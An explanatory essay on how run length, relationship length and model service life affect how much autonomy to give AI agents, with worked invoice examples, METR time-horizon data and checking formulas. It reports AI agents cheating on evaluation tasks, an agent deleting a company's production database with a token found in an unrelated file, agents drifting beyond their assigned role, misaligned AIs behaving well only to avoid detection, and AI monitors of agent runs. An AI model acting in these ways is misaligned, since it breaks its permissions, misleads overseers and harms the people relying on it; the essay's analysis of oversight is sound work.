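# How the length of an interaction bears on giving AI agents autonomy

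## Autonomy, delegation and three kinds of interaction length

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks, so it can act as well as answer questions. People and firms now give agents work that used to go to employees or contractors, such as editing code or ordering stock, and they must decide how much an agent may do before a human checks its work. Experience with people suggests that this should depend on how long the two sides have dealt with each other. A manager checks a new bookkeeper's first payments line by line but hardly checks the payments of one who has worked there for years. Whether the same approach suits AI agents depends partly on what "long" means, and it can mean at least three things.

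There is no agreed definition of an agent. The one above is close to that in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. A chatbot produces an answer and stops, whereas an agent repeatedly plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it has finished or needs a human. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent handling receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, and files the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether to look up the expense policy.

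The principal is the person or firm that delegates the work and bears the loss if it goes wrong. The operator is the company that runs the agent and earns money from its work, and it may or may not have developed the underlying model. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out that a principal who delegates hands over authority to act as well as splitting up a job, and that someone has to answer for the outcome. The task features they list as important include duration, but also how hard the result is to check and whether it can be undone. Drafting an email and sending a payment may each take an agent a few seconds, but they need quite different handling.

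### Autonomy as permission

An agent's autonomy is the set of actions it may take without prior approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues for treating autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. An agent that does well on benchmarks but must consult its user before every action has little autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) compares such an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a signature. In the paper's scheme, capability determines the highest level of autonomy an agent can be given, and the firm picks a level at or below it based on the risk, how reversible the actions are, and how much accountability the firm will accept.

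Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead grade autonomy by what a system can do, starting from a single automated task, and note that the field has no standard measure. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Capability is a reasonable measure for describing a technology, but it is the wrong one for a principal, who has to find out what an agent can do but chooses what it is permitted to do.

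Thinking of autonomy as a set of actions also lets a principal trust an agent with some decisions and not others. A firm can, for example, let an agent pay invoices without letting it choose the suppliers. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) compares willingness to delegate any decision with willingness to delegate particular kinds of decision. When the agent's values differ from the principal's, willingness to delegate any decision requires near-perfect alignment, but delegating particular kinds can be rational even with moderate misalignment if the agent's better information or wider reach brings enough gain.

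### The invoice example

Suppose a firm is considering exactly that: letting an agent pay supplier invoices with no human looking at each one. The figures are imaginary.

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Saving on each unchecked task | $20 |
| Share of agents that are unsuitable | 1 in 10 |
| Failures by a suitable agent | None |
| Failures by an unsuitable agent | 5% of tasks, at $2,400 each |
| Operator's earnings | $5 a task |
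| Amount the operator could divert on a task | $500 |
| Chance that the firm catches a diversion | 1 in 4 |

An unsuitable agent costs the firm 0.05 × $2,400 = $120 a task in botched payments and saves it $20, a net loss of $100. If the firm cannot tell the agents apart but the operator is honest, it can expect to gain 0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $100 = $8 a task by delegating. The gain would be $18 a task if the firm could turn away unsuitable agents at no cost and keep the others. An operator gains as much from one successful diversion as it earns from a hundred tasks.

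### Hidden type and hidden action

The firm faces two separate risks. Its agent may be one of the unsuitable tenth. This is a hidden type, meaning a lasting trait of the agent, such as its reliability or its aims, that the principal cannot see. The agent may also, on the operator's instructions, send $500 to the wrong account. This is a hidden action, meaning something the principal cannot see the agent do on a task.

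The distinction comes from economics. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) divides the problems between principals and agents into hidden information and hidden action. Its examples of hidden information include life insurance, where some buyers are more likely than others to die young and may know their risk better than the insurer does. Its standard example of hidden action is the physician, whose diligence a patient cannot check or infer from the outcome, because the outcome depends partly on luck.

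Each problem has its own remedy. If the firm tests the agent on a hundred old invoices whose correct treatment it already knows, an unsuitable agent will get through without a mistake only 0.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 100), so the test nearly always finds it. But the test doesn't protect against diversion, since a dishonest operator can steal only from new invoices. Threatening to end the contract over the first missing payment might well stop the diversion, because diverting money is a choice, but it will not make an unsuitable agent any better at reading invoices.

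The division is a little less clean with AI agents. Arrow's insurance buyer may know her own risk, but an operator may know no more than the firm about which kind of agent it is running, in which case asking the operator won't help. If the hidden trait is an aim rather than an error rate, it also shows in the agent's choices. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models an AI that wants either to help or to hurt its principal. The harmful type must keep its reports plausible to avoid detection. The paper also describes an earlier proposal for testing an AI that cannot tell tests from real tasks. Such tests serve both purposes, because misaligned systems either eventually reveal themselves or behave well to avoid discovery.

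*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) puts the two problems into one framework. An agent's type includes both what it wants and what it can do, and the principal needs the agent to be honest about its type and then to obey. The paper assumes that an agent can hide a capability it has but cannot fake one it lacks. Passing a well-made test therefore shows that the agent can do the work, but failing doesn't show that it can't. The model is static. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the analysis to ongoing interactions, where an agent's behaviour now can change the permissions it gets later, and the prospect of those permissions can reward or discipline its behaviour now.

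### Run length, relationship length, service life

Run length is how long an agent works between human checks. It limits how much can go wrong before anyone notices. Relationship length is how many further tasks the principal expects to give the same agent or operator. It determines the continuation value, V, what a party expects to gain from the rest of the relationship and would lose if it ended now. Service life is how long the same model, tools and settings stay in use before a change makes old evidence doubtful.

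Run length is the easiest to measure, at least roughly. Anthropic timed turns in its coding agent, Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. These figures are easy to confuse with the better-known ones from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human nearly five hours. That estimate measures the difficulty of a task in human working time and does not directly measure how long the agent runs.

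A single task can run for a week. In January 2026 the head of the coding company Cursor announced that a swarm of agents had built a web browser that "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). The run length was a week, without human intervention, but the relationship length could have been zero, since a one-off job creates no expectation of another.

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a stock-ordering agent that collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods. This task lasts longer than the browser project, but elapsed time alone is a poor guide to exposure, because the agent works in short bursts and a human decides before it commits any money.

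Even a long run may expose the principal to little risk. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude agents had produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely autonomously, with occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. The proof is 13 million lines long. The proof-checking program Lean tests every step, so there was little danger of accepting a false proof, whereas the firm has no comparable way to check that an invoice is genuine. The main risk in the proof project was a large bill for a failed attempt.

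A thousand one-minute tasks can be either a long relationship or a long run. If someone checks each result before the next task begins, the run length is one minute and the firm can stop at any point. If the agent finishes all the tasks before anyone checks, the run length is nearly 17 hours, and the firm sees the first ten results too late to act on them. Having many tasks therefore protects the principal only if the principal can learn from the results and stop along the way.

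In a two-year subscription whose model is replaced every three months, the relationship lasts much longer than any one model's service. At 100 invoices a month, the operator can expect 2,400 tasks, but no single model handles more than 300. The operator's reason to behave well can last for most of the two years, while the firm's evidence about reliability may become outdated every quarter. Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* that what holds for one generation of agents may not hold for the next. Anthropic counts four components in an agent: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails it works under), the tools and the environment. A new tool could therefore make the old record doubtful even if the model stays the same. Some evidence presumably carries over between similar versions, but how much is an empirical question, and the firm should not assume that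 all of it does.

A relationship can also have a known end or be open-ended. Suppose everyone knows that invoice 100 is the last. The operator has no future work to lose on that invoice, so the firm should expect misconduct. Good behaviour on invoice 99 can't change that, so the firm should expect misconduct there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier invoice, back to the first. Economists call this backward induction. It has to start from a known last task, which an open-ended relationship doesn't have.

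In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had people play the game repeatedly. Some games had a fixed number of rounds. In others, with the same expected length, chance decided after each round whether the game continued. People cooperated more in the games without a fixed end.

Language models are less predictable. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 of them in ten-round games with a known end. Some still cooperated most of the time in the last round, while others built up trust and then exploited it in that round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the game had an open end than when it had a fixed one, apparently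 without reasoning backwards from the end. Smaller models behaved the same in both cases. It would be rash to rely on a model to react to an end date as theory predicts. In the invoice example, though, the operator is the party with money at stake, and a company will probably notice when its contract is about to run out.

### The simple argument for more autonomy

The argument for giving agents more autonomy in longer interactions is that the principal has more evidence and the other party has more to lose.

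The invoice figures seem to support this. If the firm sees every botched payment, ten clean tasks lower the chance that its agent is unsuitable from 10% to about 6%, and a hundred lower it to less than 0.1%. With ten tasks left, the operator has $50 of future earnings to lose, and a one-in-four chance of losing it would hardly deter the operator from taking $500. With a thousand tasks left, it has $5,000 to lose, and the same chance means an average loss of $1,250, more than the $500 it could take. So the firm should check the early invoices, reduce its checks in stages, and rely on the prospect of future work to keep the operator honest.

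One awkwardness is visible already. Evidence comes from tasks already done, and the operator's stake comes from tasks still to do. In a relationship of fixed length the first grows while the second shrinks, so the firm knows most about the agent just when the operator has least reason to behave. The argument also needs several premises:

1. The firm finds out how tasks went, and finds out in time to act on it.
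2. The agent that pays the next invoice is, in the respects that matter, the agent that paid the earlier ones. Its service life has to outlast the record the firm is relying on.
3. Good results on the tasks the agent has been doing predict good results on the ones that wider permissions would add. In particular, the agent does not behave well only while someone is watching or while the sums are small.
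4. Whoever could misbehave is also whoever would lose the future work, cares about losing it, and believes that the firm really would end the contract.
5. Enough future work remains, and there is no known last task from which the incentive unravels.
6. Wider permissions do not also mean longer runs. Often they do, because a firm that stops approving individual payments tends to look less often as well. Errors then have more room to build up between checks, and the evidence that was supposed to justify the extra autonomy comes in more slowly.

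## Long unsupervised runs: how errors build up between checks

How much a longer run harms the principal depends on how often the agent makes errors and how much damage each error does before someone finds it. METR's time horizons are the best public evidence on how often agents make errors.

### Time horizons

METR hires experienced software engineers, machine learning specialists and security experts to attempt a suite of computer tasks, and measures each task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced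 the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version.

The two horizons are far apart. Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* takes the following estimates from METR's data file. The last column is the first horizon divided by the second.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
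| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

A firm that can tolerate failure half the time could give GPT-5.4 jobs that take a person nearly six hours. If it can tolerate only one failure in five, the jobs must be ones that take a person less than an hour.

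All of these models date from before May 2026. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update shows that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

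The trend is more reliable than any single figure. For the January 2026 version of its suite, METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

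Cheating is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to delegate. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR endorsed neither number. A principal who relies on the same sort of automatic test would also accept a run that passed by cheating, so the error would survive the check.

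Horizons also shrink on ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) studies coding agents' performance in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. So the 50% horizon on this work is around three hours, far short of a working week.

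In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) compares time horizons at an 80% success rate. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times longer than the horizon on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one inside Google. Faisal gives the real-work horizons as roughly 16 and 9 minutes. Naam converted the METR-style estimates from a different capability index, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. But even a much smaller gap would matter, so a firm deciding how long to leave an agent unsupervised needs error rates from its own tasks.

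### The constant-hazard model

In a 2025 essay, *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of METR's original data. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of fatally going wrong in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Statisticians call this chance per unit of time the hazard rate, λ. The probability of getting through a task of length t is then

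exp(−λt)

and success has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours succeeds on a quarter of 16-hour tasks and an eighth of 24-hour tasks.

Under this model, the task length an agent can handle at one success rate determines the length it can handle at any other. If the half-life is 8 hours, meaning the agent completes 8-hour tasks half the time, λ is ln 2 / 8, or about 0.087 per hour. Setting exp(−λt) equal to 0.8 gives t = 2.6 hours, the longest task the agent can complete 80% of the time. For 90% success, the limit is 73 minutes. If the principal can accept only one failure in a hundred, it is 7 minutes.

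In the model, a long task is a chain of steps, and failure at any step can make the whole task fail. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time gets through twenty steps 36% of the time. Ord found that the exponential curve fitted the data fairly well, and it has the advantage of needing only one number per agent.

Later evidence mostly counts against a constant hazard. If the hazard were constant, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every model. In the table above, the ratio is at least 4 for every model and exceeds 10 for one. The shape of the curve METR chose to fit could explain part of the difference, and the confidence intervals are wide, but all six ratios are above 3.1.

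Repeated attempts at the same task are a better test of whether an agent's risk of failure is constant from minute to minute. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk were constant, each attempt at such a task would have a 40% to 63% chance of success, and six attempts would all succeed less than 7% of the time. The risk evidently depends more on which task the agent gets than on the task's length.

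The link between human time and difficulty is uneven as well. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, whereas in Ord's model the agent runs fifteen times the risk on the longer task. Ord also noticed that human success rates in METR's data fell more slowly than the model predicts, perhaps because people go back and repair earlier mistakes. An agent that catches its own errors would likewise keep them from building up.

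Short tasks may be riskier than Ord's model implies. If the same 8-hour agent instead follows a curve of the kind METR fits, with a 50% horizon six times its 80% horizon (a typical ratio in the table), its 80% horizon is 80 minutes instead of 2.6 hours, and its 99% horizon is about 76 seconds instead of 7 minutes. Both 99% figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could swing the result. Ord's constant-hazard model is still a convenient first approximation for deciding how often to check, as long as the principal treats λ as a rough average.

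### How often to check

Suppose the principal checks every τ hours, each check costs c, errors arrive at a rate of λ an hour, and each error costs d an hour until a check finds it.

Checking costs c/τ an hour. In each interval the agent makes λτ errors on average. An error is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so on average it lasts τ/2 hours before the check and costs dτ/2. Errors therefore cost λτ × dτ/2 per interval, which is λdτ/2 an hour. The total is

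cost per hour = c/τ + λdτ/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where the slope is zero, that is, where c/τ² = λd/2, and so the best interval is

τ* = √(2c/λd)

If a check costs $10, an error occurs every 20 hours (λ = 0.05) and each undiscovered error costs $40 an hour, the best interval between checks is √10, or about 3.2 hours.

| Interval between checks | Checking, per hour | Errors, per hour | Total, per hour |
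|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $10.00 | $1.00 | $11.00 |
| 3.2 hours | $3.16 | $3.16 | $6.32 |
| 8 hours | $1.25 | $8.00 | $9.25 |
| 24 hours | $0.42 | $24.00 | $24.42 |

Getting the interval somewhat wrong doesn't do much harm. Leaving the agent for a whole working day leads to losses about 50% higher than at the best interval, while leaving it for a day and a night leads to losses nearly four times as high. John Young derived essentially the same formula in 1974 to work out how often a computer should save its work in case it crashes.

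The formula uses clock hours, whereas METR's figures are in hours of human work. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent with an 8-hour half-life works five times as fast as a person, its half-life is 1.6 clock hours, and λ is about 0.43 per clock hour. With the other figures unchanged, the best interval between checks drops to a little over an hour, so a faster agent needs more frequent checks even if it makes no more mistakes per task.

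The formula also assumes that a check finds every error. If each check catches only half of the errors present, an error lasts for an average of one and a half intervals instead of half an interval. The principal should then check more often, every 1.8 hours, and the total cost still rises to $10.95 an hour. The cost of an error may also grow faster than linearly with time, because later work builds on the mistake. If it grows with the square of the time, from $40 after one hour to $160 after two, the best interval is about two hours.

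If the agent can do some tasks and not others, as METR's results for GPT-5 suggest, the interval between checks should grow during a run. Suppose the agent makes an error every 100 hours on the half of a firm's tasks that suit it, and about every 11 hours on the rest. At the start, the average rate is 0.05 errors an hour, as before. After 20 hours of clean checks, the task is probably a suitable one, so the expected rate has fallen to 0.023 and the best interval has risen from 3.2 to 4.6 hours. The firm can't assume the same low rate for the next task, which may be an unsuitable one.

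Cheap checks help a great deal in theory. If a check cost 10 cents and worked as well as the $10 one, the firm could check every 19 minutes and its total cost would fall to 63 cents an hour. One candidate for a cheap check is a second AI model that watches the first. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on coding tasks, using a group of small models that read an agent's latest three steps every so often and stop the run if it looks likely to fail. Each check costs about $0.00024.

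On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the small monitor cut the cost per solved task by 4.5% when GPT-5.6 Luna did the work. It stopped 1% of the runs that would have succeeded and caught only 5% of those that would have failed. Large general-purpose models caught between 14% and 24% of the failures, but they raised the cost per solved task by 8% to 117% because each check was so expensive. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the work, Claude Opus 5 was the best judge of failure in the study, but it raised costs by 35%. On a harder benchmark, the small monitor saved 24% with GPT-5.6 Luna but stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded.

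Liang and colleagues count only computing costs, and a failed benchmark run does no damage beyond the money spent on it, so d in the formula is small. A firm whose agent could be corrupting customer records might be willing to pay for the judge that catches a third of failures.

### Actions that a later check cannot undo

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account on X. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed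 deletions. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live data and the backups, which were stored on the same volume.

No practical checking interval τ would have saved the database. The formula assumes that an error costs d an hour until someone finds it. If an error instead costs a fixed amount L the moment it happens, errors cost λL an hour however often the principal checks. The total becomes c/τ + λL, which is lowest when the principal never checks. Never checking is still a bad policy, but to prevent this kind of loss the principal has to check before the agent acts.

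Human approval before an action is worth its cost, c, if it prevents more than c in losses on average. If the agent is wrong about that kind of action with probability p, a mistake costs L, and the approver catches a fraction q of mistakes, the average saving is qpL. For example, if the agent is wrong about one deletion in a thousand, a wrong deletion costs $100,000, and the approver catches 80% of them, each approval saves $80 on average, well above the $10 that the approver's time might cost. If a mistake would cost only $200, with the same error and catch rates, each approval saves 16 cents on average. Requiring approval for every action would waste nearly all of the approver's attention.

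Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, add declining as a third option. Their agents rely on stored facts that may be out of date, such as a delivery address. A 60-day-old address may be good enough for sending printed documents but not for sending something valuable, so whether to verify a memory depends on the action as well as the memory's quality.

Their result applies easily to the invoice agent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that its stored bank details for a supplier are out of date. Verifying them costs $2 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and holding back the payment costs $20 in delay. If paying the wrong account would lose less than about $107, the agent should pay without verifying. Between $107 and about $3,040, it should verify first and pay only if the details check out. Above $3,040, it should hold the payment without running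 the check, because a check that is wrong one time in ten could not make the payment safe enough. A better check would raise that upper limit.

Wang and colleagues built a gate on this principle and tested it in a simulated environment full of deliberately outdated facts. Agents that always went ahead caused harm in 69% of cases, compared with 7% for agents with the gate. The gate also raised the share of tasks completed from 68% to 74%. To get these results, it let only 44% of proposed actions through, though ordinary work presumably involves fewer outdated facts.

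Reversibility is also partly under the principal's control. Railway eventually recovered the PocketOS data, but PocketOS could not have known at the time of the deletion that this would happen. If PocketOS had kept recent backups somewhere the agent's token couldn't reach, the same mistake would have caused an outage of some hours. The damage would then have depended on how soon someone noticed, so the check-interval formula would have applied again. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion even with nobody watching.

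### Drift

An agent can also drift from its task without making any identifiable error. Suppose a firm asks its agent to find out why one invoice doesn't match the purchase order. The agent reads the order, then the supplier's contract, then the supplier's other invoices. It notices an old address in the supplier's record and corrects it, then updates the payment terms to match the contract. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, but by the end the agent is editing supplier records, which nobody asked it to do.

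He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, call this trust drift. They treat an instruction as a limited authorisation with three parts: role (what the agent may do), goal (what it should achieve) and evidence (what it may base its actions on). They then measure how far a run has departed from each. The invoice agent left its role when it began to edit records. It would have left its goal if it had gone on to renegotiate the contract, and it would have gone beyond its permitted evidence if it had guessed the new address.

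They first tried to detect drift one step at a time, on runs in which every step used legitimate tools but the run as a whole had left its task. They tested nine measures, including the model's uncertainty and the consistency of its statements, with three different models doing the scoring. Such detectors are commonly judged by the chance that a drifting case scores higher than a harmless one, which is 50% for guessing. The best of the 27 combinations of measure and model reached 73%, and one of the uncertainty measures stayed between 47% and 56%. When a model instead scored whole runs on role, goal and evidence, the figure was between 97% and 99%.

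Those scores were calculated after the runs had finished, too late to prevent anything. For use during a run, He and colleagues built a monitor that first lists what the task requires and what would count as completing it. After each step, a language model fills in a fixed form, recording whether the step fits the agent's role, which requirement it serves, and what evidence supports it. Fixed rules then add up the deviations and determine whether to intervene. With the two larger models they tried, the monitor scored above 93% on a measure that combines the share of drifting runs caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

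Results on real drift may be worse. The researchers built the drifting runs themselves, marking where each departs from a sound run, and their threat model is an attacker who steers the agent. The monitor also had more trouble with runs that looked consistent throughout but either never finished the task or continued after finishing it. How well it caught these depended on whether an outside observer could tell that the task was complete.

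Human reviewers are more likely to catch drift if they compare the whole run with the original instruction than if they read only the last few steps or approve actions one by one. Longer runs take longer to read, but this doesn't change the best interval between checks if reading time grows in proportion to the length of the run. Suppose a check costs $10 plus $2 for each hour of work under review. The reviewer's reading then adds $2 per hour of work at any interval, so the best interval is still 3.2 hours. Shorter intervals are better only if long runs are disproportionately hard to follow, which seems likely once an agent has worked across many files or systems.

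### What run length implies for autonomy

The formula does not include the length of the relationship. A firm with one day of work for an agent and a firm with three years of it should check at the same interval if their error rates and costs are the same. A long relationship can help the second firm learn λ, which testing before use can also partly do, but the prospect of future work does not reduce the cost of an undiscovered error today.

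Better agents justify longer runs, but the best interval between checks grows only with the square root of the reduction in λ. At one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If λ fell tenfold too, the best interval would grow 3.2 times, or less if the agents also got faster. A principal who extended runs as fast as horizons grew would be checking too rarely within months.

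Permissions should be decided separately from run length, since a long run with harmless permissions can be safer than a few seconds with dangerous ones. The agents that spent a week building a web browser could waste a lot of computing time but do little other harm, whereas the PocketOS agent did its damage in nine seconds. The invoice agent could reasonably prepare payments all night, as long as the bank releases none until someone has checked the batch in the morning.

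## Testing an agent before use: when a long relationship repays the cost

Upfront verification means testing an agent, or proving its fitness, before giving it real work. Monitoring means checking the real work as it happens, so it finds a fault only after the agent has made it. A test costs the same however many tasks follow, while monitoring costs something for as long as the agent is in use. A long relationship spreads the cost of the test over more tasks, so it often favours testing, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

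A test can use live cases as long as the agent's decisions have no effect, which is called shadow mode. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a shadow-mode test at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent screened new customers for money laundering. The agent processed 27 applications correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a misconfigured rule for converting names had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. In real use, the bank would have been liable for the missed matches, and it might not have found out for a long time, since a customer whose match is missed looks the same as an innocent one.

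### The break-even point

In the invoice example, the firm expects to gain $8 a task from an untested agent and $18 if it can turn away the unsuitable ones. A perfect test is worth the difference, $10 a task, which is a one-in-ten chance of avoiding an agent that loses $100 a task. If the test costs $2,000, it pays for itself after 200 tasks. In general, the number of tasks needed is

n = C / (p × s × ℓ)

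where C is the cost of the test, p is the share of agents that are unsuitable, s is the share of those that the test catches, and ℓ is the net loss per task from using one. A test that costs the same but catches only 70% of unsuitable agents saves $7 a task and pays for itself after about 286 tasks. If it also wrongly rejects 5% of suitable agents, the firm loses another 90 cents a task in forgone savings, and the break-even point moves to about 328.

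The formula applies only if the firm would otherwise use the agent untested. If more than one agent in six is unsuitable, using an untested agent loses money on average, so the firm would otherwise do the work by hand. The test is then worth whatever the suitable agents save. A perfect test is worth most, nearly $17 a task, when exactly one agent in six is unsuitable, and it pays for itself after 120 tasks. If only one in a hundred is unsuitable, the test takes 2,000 tasks to pay for itself.

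The firm can also choose a smaller test. Suppose each old invoice costs $20 to prepare and mark. The hundred-invoice test described earlier then costs $2,000 and is almost perfect, while a 32-invoice test costs $640 and catches 81%. Over a relationship of 200 tasks, the smaller test saves about $970 more than it costs, whereas the hundred-invoice test only breaks even.

The best number of test invoices is 32 for a relationship of 200 tasks, 63 for 1,000 and 108 for 10,000. This number grows with the logarithm of the relationship's length, so increasing the length fiftyfold, from 200 tasks to 10,000, justifies a test only about three times as large. Below 40 tasks, testing even one invoice isn't worthwhile.

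### When the firm can see the faults

These calculations assume that the firm would keep using an unsuitable agent for the whole relationship, which is realistic only if it doesn't notice the botched payments. Suppose instead that the firm notices every botched payment and dismisses the agent after the first. An unsuitable agent fails on 5% of tasks, so it lasts 20 tasks on average. In that time it saves the firm $400 and causes one failure costing $2,400, a net loss of $2,000. The firm has a one in ten chance of having such an agent, so a perfect test saves it $200 on average.

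| Tasks in the relationship | Saving from a perfect test if faults stay hidden | Saving if the first fault ends the engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $80 |
| 50 | $500 | $185 |
| 200 | $2,000 | $200 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $200 |

When faults are visible, the $2,000 test never pays for itself, because the firm learns from results in use. After the first hundred tasks or so, a longer relationship adds almost nothing to the test's value.

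Most faults are only partly visible. If the firm notices only a fraction v of failures, an unsuitable agent stays in use for 20/v tasks on average, and a perfect test can save at most $200/v. The $2,000 test can therefore pay for itself only if the firm misses more than nine failures in ten. If the firm notices one failure in twenty, the test breaks even after about 277 tasks. Noticing failures late has a similar but weaker effect. If the firm discovers every failure a hundred tasks late, an unsuitable agent stays in use for 120 tasks on average, and the test can save up to $1,200.

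So a long relationship makes testing much more valuable mainly when faults stay hidden. An unpaid supplier will complain, which reveals the fault. The bank's missed sanctions matches stay hidden because nobody both knows about them and has a reason to report them.

Severe faults change the calculation however long the relationship lasts. Suppose a failure costs $500,000 instead of $2,400. An untested agent then has an expected failure cost of $2,500 on its first task, which is more than the price of the test, and dismissing the agent afterwards doesn't recover the money. The firm should therefore not use an untested agent even once. If it has only one invoice to process, it should do the work by hand rather than buy the test, because that costs only the $20 the agent would have saved. Compared with doing the work by hand, a perfect test pays for itself after 112 tasks.

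With faults this severe, the test must also miss very few unsuitable agents. The hundred-invoice test misses only 0.6% of them, but at $500,000 a failure, that still leaves an expected loss of about $15 a task, most of the $18 the firm hoped to gain.

### How much a clean test proves

In the invoice example the firm knows that agents come in two kinds and how often the bad kind fails. In practice it may know only that its agent made no mistakes in n trials. If the agent's true failure rate is f, the chance of this happening is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives, very nearly,

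f = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean run of n trials therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/n.

A hundred invoices processed without a mistake show that the agent's failure rate is below 3%. This firm needs stronger evidence, since failures on 3% of tasks would cost an average of $72 a task and the agent saves only $20. The agent is worth using if it fails less than once in 120 tasks, and showing that takes about 360 trials without a mistake. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000, or $60,000 at $20 an invoice. If the agent makes one mistake during that longer test, the test needs about 4,700 trials in total.

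The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), where Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove they were as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

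That is the easiest case. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving over 400 years. Kalra and Paddock also noted that the safer the cars become, the harder it is to measure their safety, because failures become rarer. They concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

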